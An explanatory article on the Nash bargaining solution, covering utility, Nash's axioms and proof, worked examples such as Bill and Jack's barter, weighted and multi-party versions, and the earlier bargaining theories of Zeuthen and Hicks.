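# The Nash bargaining solution: its axioms, its origins in the work of Zeuthen, Nash and Harsanyi, and its use in multi-agent AI

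## What is a bargaining problem?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for settling how two or more parties share what they can gain by cooperating. It selects the possible agreement that maximises the product of their gains. A party's gain is how much more it gets from the agreement than it would if the talks failed. The American mathematician John Nash published the rule in 1950 and derived it from a few axioms, which are general conditions he thought a solution should meet. Economists apply it to wage disputes and other deals, and AI researchers have built it into negotiation protocols and training targets for software agents.

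The economist John Harsanyi (1989), in *Bargaining*, defined bargaining as negotiation about the terms of possible cooperation. For example, if an owner values a house at 200,000 and a buyer values it at 250,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. They share an interest in trading, but every extra thousand the seller receives is a thousand more the buyer pays. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed larger cases with the same structure: a single seller facing a single buyer, two states trading with each other, and an employer negotiating with a union.

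### Edgeworth's range of agreements

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, asked how far self-interest alone determines the terms of a deal. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday under a contract with two terms, the wage and the amount of labour. If they start from a random contract, they can usually change the terms in a way that suits both, and they will keep doing so until any further change that helps one hurts the other. Edgeworth called such a contract a settlement, and he showed that settlements form a line, the contract curve. The usable stretch of the curve runs from the settlement where Friday does no better than he would with no contract to the one where Crusoe does no better.

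Both men want to be somewhere on that stretch, but they prefer opposite ends of it, and self-interest alone does not determine where they settle. Edgeworth wrote that the choice is "arbitrary in the absence of arbitration", and he expected deadlock, or haggling in which each side hides how far it would go. In an ordinary market, competition removes this difficulty. If Friday could work for a hundred other employers, Crusoe could not hold him to a bad wage, and with enough traders on both sides the range shrinks to a single price. This is why Roth, in *Game-theoretic models of bargaining*, placed pure bargaining at the opposite extreme from perfect competition.

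Edgeworth thought the same gap affected political contracts between nations and classes, and that people would come to demand a principle for closing it. He rejected equal shares of the product because an equal split may lie off the contract curve, in which case both parties will gain by abandoning it. He proposed instead the settlement with the greatest total utility. He argued that selfish parties might accept it because neither can count on getting its own way, and this settlement would replace an uncertain outcome with a certain one. To add up the utilities, he took as a common unit the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can perceive, and counted one person's unit the same as another's. He conceded that the equality of such units was "a first principle incapable of proof".

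Later economists looked for an answer that did not need this unit. Frederik Zeuthen proposed a theory in 1930 and John Hicks proposed another in 1932. Harsanyi (1956) compared both with Nash's in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Usher (2008), however, argued in *Mysterious Bargaining* that bargaining is still indeterminate, and that our confidence that people will strike bargains comes from experience rather than theorems.

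### Utility

Nash measured what each party wants by utility, as defined in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Utility is a number that summarises a person's choices among lotteries. Nash illustrated it with a Mr. Smith who may receive a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith prefers the Cadillac to the Buick and the Buick to no car, we can give no car a utility of 0 and the Cadillac a utility of 1. The Buick's utility is then the probability p at which Smith does not care whether he gets the Buick for sure or a lottery that yields the Cadillac with probability p and nothing otherwise. If that happens at p = 0.7, the Buick has utility 0.7.

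The construction works only if Smith can rank any two prospects, his rankings are transitive, and swapping one part of a lottery for something he likes equally well doesn't change how he ranks the whole lottery. Under these and similar assumptions, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between the two cars then has a utility of 0.85 for Smith.

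The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If no car were assigned 10 and the Cadillac 30, the Buick would be at 24 and the coin toss at 27, and every prediction about what Smith chooses would be the same. In general, if u is a utility function for a person, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both zero and unit. A change of scale preserves the ratios of differences, so on either utility scale the step from no car to a Buick is seven tenths of the step from no car to a Cadillac.

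Utilities of this kind therefore cannot be compared between people without a further assumption. If a Ms. Jones also has utility 1 for a Cadillac and 0 for no car, that is only because her scale was set that way by convention. Each person's choices show the relative sizes of the differences between their own utilities, but not whether a difference for Smith is larger than one for Jones.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that a theory of bargaining needs more than each party's ranking of the agreements, since bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". Lotteries are a natural way to include this strength of preference. A party that holds out for better terms is gambling that the talks will not collapse, so its taste for gambles affects how hard it will push.

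### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Once each of the two parties has a utility function, any agreement can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are their utilities. The feasible set contains every point the parties can reach through an agreement or a lottery over agreements. The disagreement point gives their utilities if they don't agree. A bargaining problem consists of the feasible set and the disagreement point.

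In an example from Nash, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can barter but have no money. Nash assigned each object a utility for each of them and assumed for simplicity that the utilities of several objects add up. The book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and the pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Swapping them gives Bill a gain of 8 and Jack a gain of 3. The zero of each utility scale is arbitrary, so Nash set it at the outcome without cooperation. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 0), and this trade is the point (8, 3). In another trade, Bill gives the book and the whip for the knife, which yields the point (2, 4).

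Each trade gives a separate point, and lotteries between trades fill the gaps. If Bill and Jack agree to toss a coin to choose between the two trades, each expects the average of his two gains, which gives the point (5, 3.5), halfway along the line that joins the other two. Other odds give the other points on the line. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so allowing lotteries makes every feasible set convex. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edge, which guarantees that a best point exists.

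Bill and Jack can both do better than swapping the book for the pen. If Bill adds the whip and the bat, and Jack adds the knife, each gains a further 2, which brings them to (10, 5). An agreement is Pareto optimal if no change could benefit one party without harming another. The Pareto optimal points lie along the outer edge of the feasible set, called its frontier. They are the modern counterpart of Edgeworth's settlements.

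As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, disagreement differs from every other outcome because any party can bring it about alone by refusing, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. No party will therefore accept less than its disagreement utility. Agreements that give each party at least that much are called individually rational.

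### Two parties dividing one unit of money

The theories that follow are easier to work through with a smaller problem. A and B can divide one unit of money if they agree on how to split it. A receives a share x and B receives 1 − x. A's utility equals its share, and B's utility is the square root of its share. If they don't agree, both get zero utility.

The square root describes B's attitude to risk. For B, a quarter of the money has utility 0.5, the same as a coin toss for all or nothing, so B would accept a guaranteed quarter in place of the toss. A would want a guaranteed half, which makes B the more risk-averse. The square root does not mean that B enjoys money less than A or needs it more.

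| A's share x | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Sum if B's unit is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.98 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.91 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third columns give points on the frontier, where B's utility is the square root of one minus A's utility. This curve bulges outward, so for any lottery over divisions, some definite division is at least as good for both parties. For example, tossing a coin for the whole unit gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, while an even split gives A 0.5 and B 0.71. The feasible set also includes every point below the curve, down to zero utility for each party, because the parties can combine any division with some chance of no deal.

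Every division of the whole unit is both individually rational and Pareto optimal. The two conditions therefore rule out only wasting money, and they don't determine how A and B split it. Edgeworth found the same indeterminacy in his example of Crusoe and Friday.

His remedy of maximizing the sum of utilities fails here too, as the last two columns show. The sum is largest when A takes three quarters of the money. But B's unit of utility is arbitrary, and halving it doubles all of B's utilities without changing any of B's choices. The sum is then largest when B gets everything, which gives A no reason to agree. Equalizing utilities has the same problem, since A's share would be about 0.62 on the original scale and about 0.83 after the change. A rule that uses only von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities must therefore divide the money the same way whatever units the analyst chooses.

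Usher noted that a simple division of a pie leaves out, among other things, the cost of bargaining, doubts about whether the other side will keep its word, and disagreement about the size of the pie. Reducing the problem to utilities discards still more. Kıbrıs used the same two utility functions, with the roles swapped, for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. In Nash's framework, that negotiation and the division of money between A and B are the same problem and must have the same solution in utilities. Who produced the surplus, or who needs it more, makes no difference unless it changes the feasible set or the disagreement point. De Clippel (2009) observed that most other branches of economics do not work purely in utilities, and Kıbrıs noted that critics of the theory have repeatedly objected to this feature.

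### What a theory of bargaining can claim

A theory that selects one point on the frontier may be meant as a claim that a fair arbitrator ought to choose that point, that two fully rational parties would agree on it, or that people who bargain in real life end up near it. These claims need different support. If laboratory subjects keep splitting money equally whatever their utilities, that counts against the theory as a prediction about people, but an arbitrator could still have good reasons to follow it.

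Edgeworth was looking for a principle of arbitration, and Howard Raiffa (1952) studied the arbitrator's problem in *Arbitration Schemes for Generalized Two-Person Games*, soon after Nash's paper appeared. Nash's aim is less clear. He wanted to determine how much satisfaction each party "should expect to get", which sounds like a forecast, but he also called the result a fair bargain. Kıbrıs reads him as describing what bargainers do. But Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Few real negotiators fit that description, so his paper makes most sense as an account of what ideally rational parties would agree on.

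Game theorists distinguish cooperative from non-cooperative theory. Cooperative theory assumes that the parties can talk freely and make binding agreements, and it derives an outcome directly from the feasible set and the disagreement point. Nash's 1950 paper takes this approach. Non-cooperative theory specifies the moves, such as who may make an offer and when, and works out what each player would do in its own interest.

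In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) doubted that cooperative and non-cooperative games could be kept separate. He imagined two players who have until midnight to agree on how to divide $100, when a referee checks whether their current offers are compatible. Because recording an offer takes some time, however little, there is a last moment, the same for both players, at which they can begin to change their offers. Each must then act without seeing the other's final move, so the talks end in a non-cooperative game. If that game has a predictable and efficient outcome, either player can secure it by refusing to agree earlier, so neither will accept less and the earlier discussion makes no difference. Schelling added that the final game may have no such predictable outcome, in which case the earlier discussion can matter.

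Nash contributed a central idea to each branch, and their names are easy to confuse. A Nash equilibrium, which belongs to non-cooperative theory, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains. Suppose A and B each secretly write down a demand, and they receive what they asked for only if the two demands fit within the one unit. Otherwise they get nothing. If A asks for 0.9 and B for 0.1, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, since asking for more would leave them with nothing and asking for less would bring them less. The same is true of 0.5 and 0.5 and every other exact division, so all of these are Nash equilibria, but only one is the Nash solution.

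## Which axioms did Nash set out, and why do they single out one agreement?

Nash's method for choosing one division out of many began as student work. Nash recalled in *John F. Nash Jr*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, that the idea came to him during an elective course in international economics at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Harold Kuhn, a mathematician who had known him since graduate school, said in a seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that Nash wrote a paper on bargaining for the course without knowing that game theory existed. Kuhn thought it was possibly the only economics course Nash ever took. A biography from the Abel Prize (2015) dates the writing to Nash's second term at Princeton. Both accounts can be right, since the version published in *Econometrica* in April 1950 uses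 von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, and Nash thanks both men in it for their advice. In the paper's example, Bill and Jack trade objects including a bat, a ball, a toy and a knife. Kuhn took these objects as evidence of a teenage author, and said that nobody could persuade Nash to change them.

Economists had long supposed that the outcome of bargaining depends on "bargaining ability", a vague notion that *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) traced as far as von Neumann and Morgenstern. Nash removed this notion by assuming that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's tastes. He also assumed that each party can compare its own desires accurately, which gives each a utility function. Because each knows the other's tastes, neither can bluff about how far it would go, as Edgeworth expected them to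 do when haggling. If both are equally skilled, any difference between what they receive must come from the feasible set or the disagreement point.

### The four axioms

A solution, in Nash's sense, is a rule f that assigns one feasible point f(S, d) to every bargaining problem with feasible set S and disagreement point d. Nash set out conditions that the rule should meet across all problems, rather than saying directly which point is best in a given problem, and showed that only one rule meets those conditions. Textbooks now usually list four conditions.

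| Axiom | What it requires | In symbols | In Nash's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No feasible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other | If y ∈ S, y₁ ≥ f₁(S, d) and y₂ ≥ f₂(S, d), then y = f(S, d) | Assumption 6 |
| Symmetry | Parties in interchangeable positions get equal utility | If d₁ = d₂, and (b, a) ∈ S whenever (a, b) ∈ S, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d) | Assumption 8 |
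| Scale invariance | A new zero or unit of utility changes the numbers but not the agreement | If each (x₁, x₂) in S, and d too, becomes (k₁x₁ + c₁, k₂x₂ + c₂) with k₁, k₂ > 0, then so does f(S, d) | Part of the definition of utility |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing agreements that were not chosen leaves the chosen one unchanged | If S ⊆ T and f(T, d) ∈ S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d) | Assumption 7 |

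Pareto optimality and symmetry apply to one problem at a time. Symmetry does not constrain the answer to most problems, including the one in which A has linear utility and B has square-root utility, because swapping the two parties changes the feasible set. Scale invariance and independence connect the answers to different problems, so we can use a problem with an obvious answer to solve one whose answer is not obvious.

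Nash numbered his assumptions from 1 to 8. The first five concern a single person's choices among lotteries and yield the utility functions, so only 6, 7 and 8 restrict the solution. Assumption 6 is slightly weaker than the modern axiom because it excludes only agreements that both parties could improve on, but that is enough for his proof. Scale invariance is not among the numbered assumptions. After setting the zeros of the utility functions at the disagreement point, Nash could still choose their units, and he chose units that suited the proof. This is legitimate only if the agreement does not depend on the units. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, listed this independence as a separate condition, noting that he was being more explicit than Nash.

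Nash justified two of his assumptions in a sentence each. Pareto optimality expresses each party's wish to get as much as it can, and symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill. He thought independence was more complicated and gave this argument for it. Suppose two rational people would agree on a certain bargain as fair if T were the set of possible bargains, and let S be a smaller set within T that still contains this bargain. They should then also be willing to make an agreement "of lesser restrictiveness", which only rules out the bargains outside S. This would put them in the same position as two people whose possible bargains were S from the start, so the fair bargain in S should be the same as in T.

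For example, if A and B would settle on two thirds of the money for A, they should still do so when a law forbids A to take more than four fifths. This reasoning depends on the forbidden divisions having had no part in making two thirds acceptable, and critics of the axiom deny that. Kıbrıs calls the axiom "contraction independence", a name that does not imply that the removed agreements are irrelevant.

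### The proof

Nash's theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It selects the point of S that maximises the Nash product,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among the points that give each party at least its disagreement utility.

This rule satisfies the axioms. Raising one party's gain without lowering the other's increases the product, so the maximum is Pareto optimal. In a symmetric problem, if (a, b) has the largest product, so does (b, a), and since there is only one maximum, a must equal b. A change of units multiplies every product by the same number, and a change of zero point cancels out in the subtraction. A point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it.

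The harder half is to show that no other rule will do. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0).

1. Find the feasible point with the largest product. There is one because the feasible set is bounded and includes its edge. There is only one because the set is convex, and the point halfway between two different points with the same product has a larger product. For instance, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, but (2.5, 2.5) has a product of 6.25.

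2. Call the best point (p, q). Divide all of the first party's utilities by p and all of the second's by q, which moves the best point to (1, 1). Every product changes by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest product, which is now 1.

3. No point of the rescaled set has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose (3, 0) were feasible. By convexity, the point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (3, 0) would be feasible too. That point is (1.2, 0.9), and its product is 1.08, which is impossible if the largest product is 1. The same reasoning excludes any point (1 + s, 1 + t) with s + t > 0. Going a fraction e of the way towards it gives a product of 1 + e(s + t) + e²st, which exceeds 1 once e is small enough.

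4. Draw a square that contains the whole rescaled set, has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and is symmetric about the line u₁ = u₂. A large enough square will do, because the set is bounded. Now treat the square as the feasible set of a new problem. By symmetry, the solution to this problem lies on the line u₁ = u₂. By Pareto optimality, it is the outermost point of the square on that line, which is (1, 1).

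5. Remove from the square every point that is not in the rescaled feasible set. The point (1, 1) survives, so by independence it is also the solution for the rescaled set. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is (p, q), the point with the largest product.

The proof relies most on independence. The square usually contains many combinations of utilities that the parties could never reach, and the proof works only if these do not affect the outcome.

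The proof also gives a reason for multiplying gains rather than adding them, as Edgeworth had. In the rescaled units, (1, 1) gives both parties the same gain and has the largest sum of any feasible point. In most units, the agreement with the largest total gain differs from the one with equal gains, but there is always one choice of units in which they are the same agreement, and that agreement is the Nash solution. The units come from the bargaining problem itself, so nobody has to compare A's satisfaction with B's.

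### Dividing the money

When A receives x of the one unit of money, A's gain is x and B's gain is √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, x√(1 − x). The square of this product, x²(1 − x), peaks at the same x and is simpler to maximise. Its derivative, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3, so A gets two thirds of the money and B gets one third.

| A's share x | A's gain | B's gain | Product | Sum in rescaled units |
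|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.354 | 1.97 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.385 | 2.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.99 |

Halving B's unit of utility would double every product in the table and leave two thirds as the best share. The same kind of rescaling can change which share maximizes the sum of utilities. The last column applies step 2 of the proof by dividing A's gain by 0.67 and B's by 0.58, then adding the results. No split brings this total above 2.

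A receives twice as much as B because of B's attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, where the utilities have the same form, the split is even if both sides have linear utility or both have square-root utility. The uneven split comes from the difference between the two sides' attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs reports a general result of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a party does better under the Nash solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

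From an even split, moving a hundredth of the money to A raises A's gain by 2 per cent and lowers B's by only about 1 per cent, so the product of the gains rises. Once A has two thirds, the same move raises A's gain and lowers B's by the same 1.5 per cent, so the product stops rising. Along a smooth frontier, the Nash solution is the point where a small concession lowers one side's gain by the same percentage as it raises the other's.

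### Bill and Jack

In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 10 and Jack gains 5 when the two boys trade Bill's book, whip and bat for Jack's pen and knife. If Jack adds the toy and Bill adds the ball, Bill gains 2 more and Jack loses nothing. This larger trade is the Nash solution. Bill gives up four objects worth 8 to him and receives three worth 20, for a gain of 12. Jack gives up objects worth 4 to him and receives objects worth 9, for a gain of 5.

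| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, whip, bat | pen, knife | 10 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 |

Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, pointed out that Bill, oddly, gives away the ball although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 for him and 4 for Jack, which have a larger sum but a smaller product. The ball compensates Jack. Giving it up reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter, and the boys have no money with which to make the transfer at a smaller loss. Weiß and Helmedag also found that if the boys swap single objects, one for one, and only when both benefit, they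 end up at 14 and 4, so they have to trade objects in bundles to reach the Nash solution.

Money simplifies the problem. Nash noted that if both parties value money in proportion to its amount over the relevant range, the solution gives them equal monetary profits. The house worth 200,000 to its owner and 250,000 to the buyer would then sell for 225,000. If the boys' utilities are also amounts of money, they should exchange only the objects that the recipient values more, which means Bill trades his book for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 18 from this trade and Jack gains nothing, so Bill pays Jack 9, leaving each with a profit of 9.

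But Bill gained 12 from barter and now gains only 9. Weiß and Helmedag concluded that he might prefer to do without money. If the boys had already agreed to barter and treated that deal as their fallback, the same rule would split only the one extra unit, giving them 12.5 and 5.5. Both calculations follow Nash's formula but use different disagreement points, which the theory takes as given.

### What happens without each axiom

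Pareto optimality is almost superfluous. Roth proved that it can be replaced by the condition that each party gets more than its disagreement utility. To see why, suppose a rule gave A and B utilities of (0.3, 0.3) when they could have had (0.6, 0.6). Then double the size of both units, so that all the utilities halve. Scale invariance makes the new solution (0.15, 0.15). But the halved feasible set lies inside the original one and still contains (0.3, 0.3), since that is where (0.6, 0.6) has moved to, so independence requires the solution to stay at (0.3, 0.3). The same contradiction arises for any wasteful rule, except one that always leaves the parties at (0, 0). So if no party ever gets less than its disagreement utility, the other three axioms allow just two rules, the Nash solution and permanent disagreement.

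Dropping scale invariance allows rules that compare one person's utility with another's, such as maximising the sum of utilities or equalising them. These rules make sense if the units of utility mean something outside the bargaining problem. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) derived the rule of maximising the sum from axioms that omit scale invariance, and suggested using it where utilities measure willingness to pay.

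Peitler's preferred rule shows what can happen without independence. It removes the arbitrary units by setting each party's utility to 0 at disagreement and 1 at its best possible agreement, and then maximises the sum. For A and B, whose utilities already run from 0 to 1, it gives A three quarters of the money. Suppose a law forbids A to take more than four fifths. A's best possible share falls from 1 to 0.8, so any given share now gives A a higher rescaled utility. The sum is then largest when A gets the full four fifths, so a law that only removes some of A's best options has increased A's share. The Nash solution gives A two thirds with or without the law. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the best-known rival of Nash's, also uses each party's best possible agreement and violates independence.

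### Unequal weights

Without symmetry, the remaining axioms leave one number open. Suppose both parties have linear utility and divide one unit of money, so that the feasible set is a triangle with the frontier u₁ + u₂ = 1. The rule may now select any point on this line, say (a, 1 − a). That choice fixes the solution to every other problem. By changing units, we can stretch the triangle into any other right-angled triangle with its corner at the disagreement point. If the feasible set has a different shape, we can find a triangle that surrounds it and touches it at the selected point, and independence then transfers the solution from the triangle to the set. The resulting rule maximises

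u₁^a · u₂^(1−a),

where u₁ and u₂ are gains over the disagreement point. This is the weighted, or asymmetric, Nash solution, and a = 1/2 gives the original one. At the extremes of a = 1 and a = 0, one party takes everything it can. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credited Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten with proposing these solutions in 1972, and Ehud Kalai with a much simpler derivation in 1977.

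The weight a is the share that A would get if A and B, both indifferent to risk, were dividing money. Economists usually call this weight "bargaining power", a broader reading than the derivation supports. The axioms do not explain where such power comes from.

Models of the bargaining process suggest some sources of the parties' weights. In a model by Binmore and colleagues, the parties take turns making offers and dislike waiting. When the time between offers is very short, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate. If A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent, A has a weight of two thirds. If the parties are instead driven mainly by the fear that an outside event will end the talks, their weights become equal. In other models that Anbarci and Sun surveyed, a party's weight is its probability of making the next proposal.

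We cannot infer the weight from an observed agreement unless we also know the parties' utilities. In the problem with B's square-root utility, a weight of a gives A the share 2a/(1 + a), so a weight of one third leads to an even split of the money. Equal weights also lead to an even split when both parties have the same attitude to risk. Someone who saw only the even split could not tell whether A had less weight and B was more cautious, or whether the two had equal weights and the same attitude to risk.

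Weights that reflect impatience also depend on how the analyst writes the utility functions. The analyst can represent a person's preferences over amounts of money and dates by a utility u multiplied by a discount factor for each period of delay. Squaring the whole expression, including the discount factor, changes the numbers but represents the same preferences. By raising each party's utility to a suitable power, the analyst can therefore make the weights equal without changing the predicted agreement, so Binmore and colleagues warned against pressing the interpretation of the weights as impatience too far. The analyst loses this freedom if the utilities are derived from preferences over lotteries, because u and u² then describe different attitudes to risk.

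As Anbarci and Sun observed, economists who model how workers find jobs, or how buyers find sellers, often use unequal weights and justify them by differences in patience. But the same models usually assume, for simplicity, that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. Differences in patience therefore can't justify the weight in such a model, and it is simply an adjustable number that sets how the two sides share the surplus.

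### More parties, and sums of logarithms

The rule extends directly to n parties who must all agree. The Nash solution is the feasible point that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) … (uₙ − dₙ),

and the same four axioms single it out. Suppose a third party C, with linear utility like A's, joins the division of money. If A, B and C receive x, y and z, the product is x · √y · z, and it is largest when A and C get 0.4 each and B gets 0.2. The formula takes no account of what two of the three could achieve by making a deal without the other.

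In the weighted product, each party's gain is raised to its own power wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A larger weight is like having more people on one's side. If A's side were two people who each received A's utility, the unweighted product for three parties would be u₁ · u₁ · u₂, which is largest at the same point as the two-party product with A's weight set to two thirds.

Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number has a larger logarithm, the same agreement also maximises

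w₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + wₙ log(uₙ − dₙ).

Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. Changing the units of one party's gains doesn't affect the ranking of agreements, because multiplying those gains by 10, for example, adds the same constant to every agreement's sum of logarithms. Doubling a party's gain adds the same amount to the sum whether the gain goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the Nash solution never leaves a party without a gain when some agreement would benefit everyone.

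Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, explained why scale invariance leads to logarithms. Suppose an arbitrator ranks all possible combinations of gains and picks the best feasible one. If units don't matter, the ranking of two combinations can depend only on the ratio of each party's gain in one to its gain in the other. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two gains. If the ranking is complete, has no sudden jumps, and always favors more for everyone, the arbitrator must compare combinations by adding up these differences with fixed weights. Symmetry then makes the weights equal.

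Nakada and Nakamura weakened the independence axiom to allow for arbitrators who cannot rank every pair of agreements, for example because they care about both equality and total gain and have no fixed way of trading one off against the other. The resulting rules may select more than one agreement, and they always include the ones that some weighted Nash solution would select.

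## What had Zeuthen and Hicks proposed, and what did Harsanyi make of it?

Nash's axioms identify an agreement without describing the offers, refusals and concessions that lead to it. Two economists had already tried to explain that process, both with wage disputes in mind. Frederik Zeuthen of the University of Copenhagen first published his theory in 1928, and the English version, *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, came out in 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper. The British economist John Hicks proposed another in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. In 1956 Harsanyi showed that Zeuthen's process leads to the Nash solution.

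### Zeuthen on the risk of conflict

Edgeworth had left the outcome of bargaining undetermined within a range, and Zeuthen wanted to predict a single outcome. The University of Copenhagen's bibliography of his work, *Frederik Zeuthen*, lists a 1929 article in German whose title means "undetermined wage problems". In *The Theory of Bargaining*, a survey of how economists explain strikes, Sapsford credits Zeuthen with the first theory that predicts a single outcome.

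Zeuthen imagined a union and an employer who have each named a wage. Each side can accept the other's wage or insist on its own. If it insists, the other side may give in, or there may be a conflict, meaning an indefinite strike or lockout. Zeuthen asked how much risk of conflict each side would accept for the chance of getting the wage it named.

Suppose each worker brings the employer 80 a day and could earn 40 elsewhere, and the employer earns nothing if there is a conflict. The union asks for a wage of 65 and the employer offers 50. Each worker would get 10 more than the fallback of 40 by accepting the offer, and 25 more by insisting on 65 and winning. Insisting is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning is above 10/25, so the union can tolerate a risk of conflict of up to 60 per cent. The employer would keep 30 per worker at the wage it offers and 15 at the wage the union wants,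 so it can tolerate a risk of up to 50 per cent. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side that can tolerate less risk makes the next concession, which in this case is the employer.

The largest tolerable risk is the party's risk limit. To derive it in general, let p be the probability that holding out ends in conflict. Holding out then gives the party its own offer with probability 1 − p and the disagreement outcome with probability p, while accepting gives it the other side's offer for certain. The two choices are equally good when

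p = (own offer − other's offer) / (own offer − disagreement),

where each term is that party's own utility from the outcome named. The numerator is what the party gives up by accepting, and the denominator is what it stands to lose if it insists and the talks fail. The limit is 1 if the other side offers no more than disagreement would bring, and it falls to 0 as the offers come together.

The party that concedes doesn't have to accept the other side's full demand. It only has to move far enough that the other side has the lower limit and must concede next. If the limits are equal, both concede, because Zeuthen thought a conflict would then be "the greater evil to each". In the wage example, a series of small concessions would bring the two sides together at 60, which splits the 40 at stake equally.

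### Hicks on the length of a strike

In Hicks's account, a union can get a higher wage than the employer would freely pay only because it can threaten a strike that would cost the employer more. That cost depends on how long the employer expects the strike to last. The employer's concession curve shows the highest wage the employer would pay to avoid a strike of each expected length. It starts at the wage the employer would pay under no pressure and rises because longer strikes cost more. As Pantsios and Polachek (2017) explain, it flattens near the wage that would bankrupt the firm.

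The union's resistance curve shows, for each wage, how long the workers would strike rather than accept less. They would stay out much longer to avoid a very low wage than to raise an already high one, so the curve slopes down. It ends at the longest strike the union could organise, whatever the wage.

Suppose the employer would pay 20 an hour without a union, a strike costs it 50,000 a week, and each extra unit on the hourly wage costs it 200,000 over the life of the contract. The employer would then raise the wage to 21 to avoid a four-week strike and to 22 to avoid an eight-week strike.

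| Hourly wage | Shortest strike the employer would pay this wage to avoid | Longest strike the union would endure rather than take less |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 12 weeks |
| 21 | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 22 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 23 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |

If the union demands 23, the employer refuses, because it would pay that wage only to avoid a twelve-week strike, and the workers will give up after six weeks. If the union demands 21, the employer agrees, but the union could have had more. The curves cross at 22, which Hicks called "the highest wage which skilful negotiation can extract from the employer".

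Economists have disagreed about whether Hicks meant this wage as a prediction. Sapsford resolves the dispute by finding two versions of the theory in the book. In one, both sides know both curves and settle where the curves cross, and there are no strikes. In the other, the union does not know where the employer's curve lies. It opens with a high claim and lowers it as it learns more. The curves then mark only the limits of what each side would accept, and the theory does not predict a single wage.

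Strikes occur only in the second version. Hicks blamed most of them on "faulty negotiation", in which the employer and the union's representatives disagree about how long the workers will hold out, and neither finds out in time. He allowed one other cause, that a union may strike now and then to keep the weapon from growing rusty. Hicks did not explain why experienced negotiators would keep making such costly mistakes, or how two sides with different estimates would move toward the crossing point. Cramton and Tracy (1992) remarked that a theory of why strikes happen had been slow to develop. In their model, the firm knows more than the union about what it can afford, and a dispute signals how much the firm is willing to pay.

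The curves are also hard to check against data. Hicks expected the union's resistance to weaken during a strike as its money ran out, and the employer's curve to shift with the prospects for trade. Several studies in the 1970s estimated the curves from the two sides' offers and counteroffers during strikes. Sapsford objects that a falling wage demand may be either a movement along the union's curve or a shift of the whole curve, and that the estimates therefore have little to do with what Hicks described.

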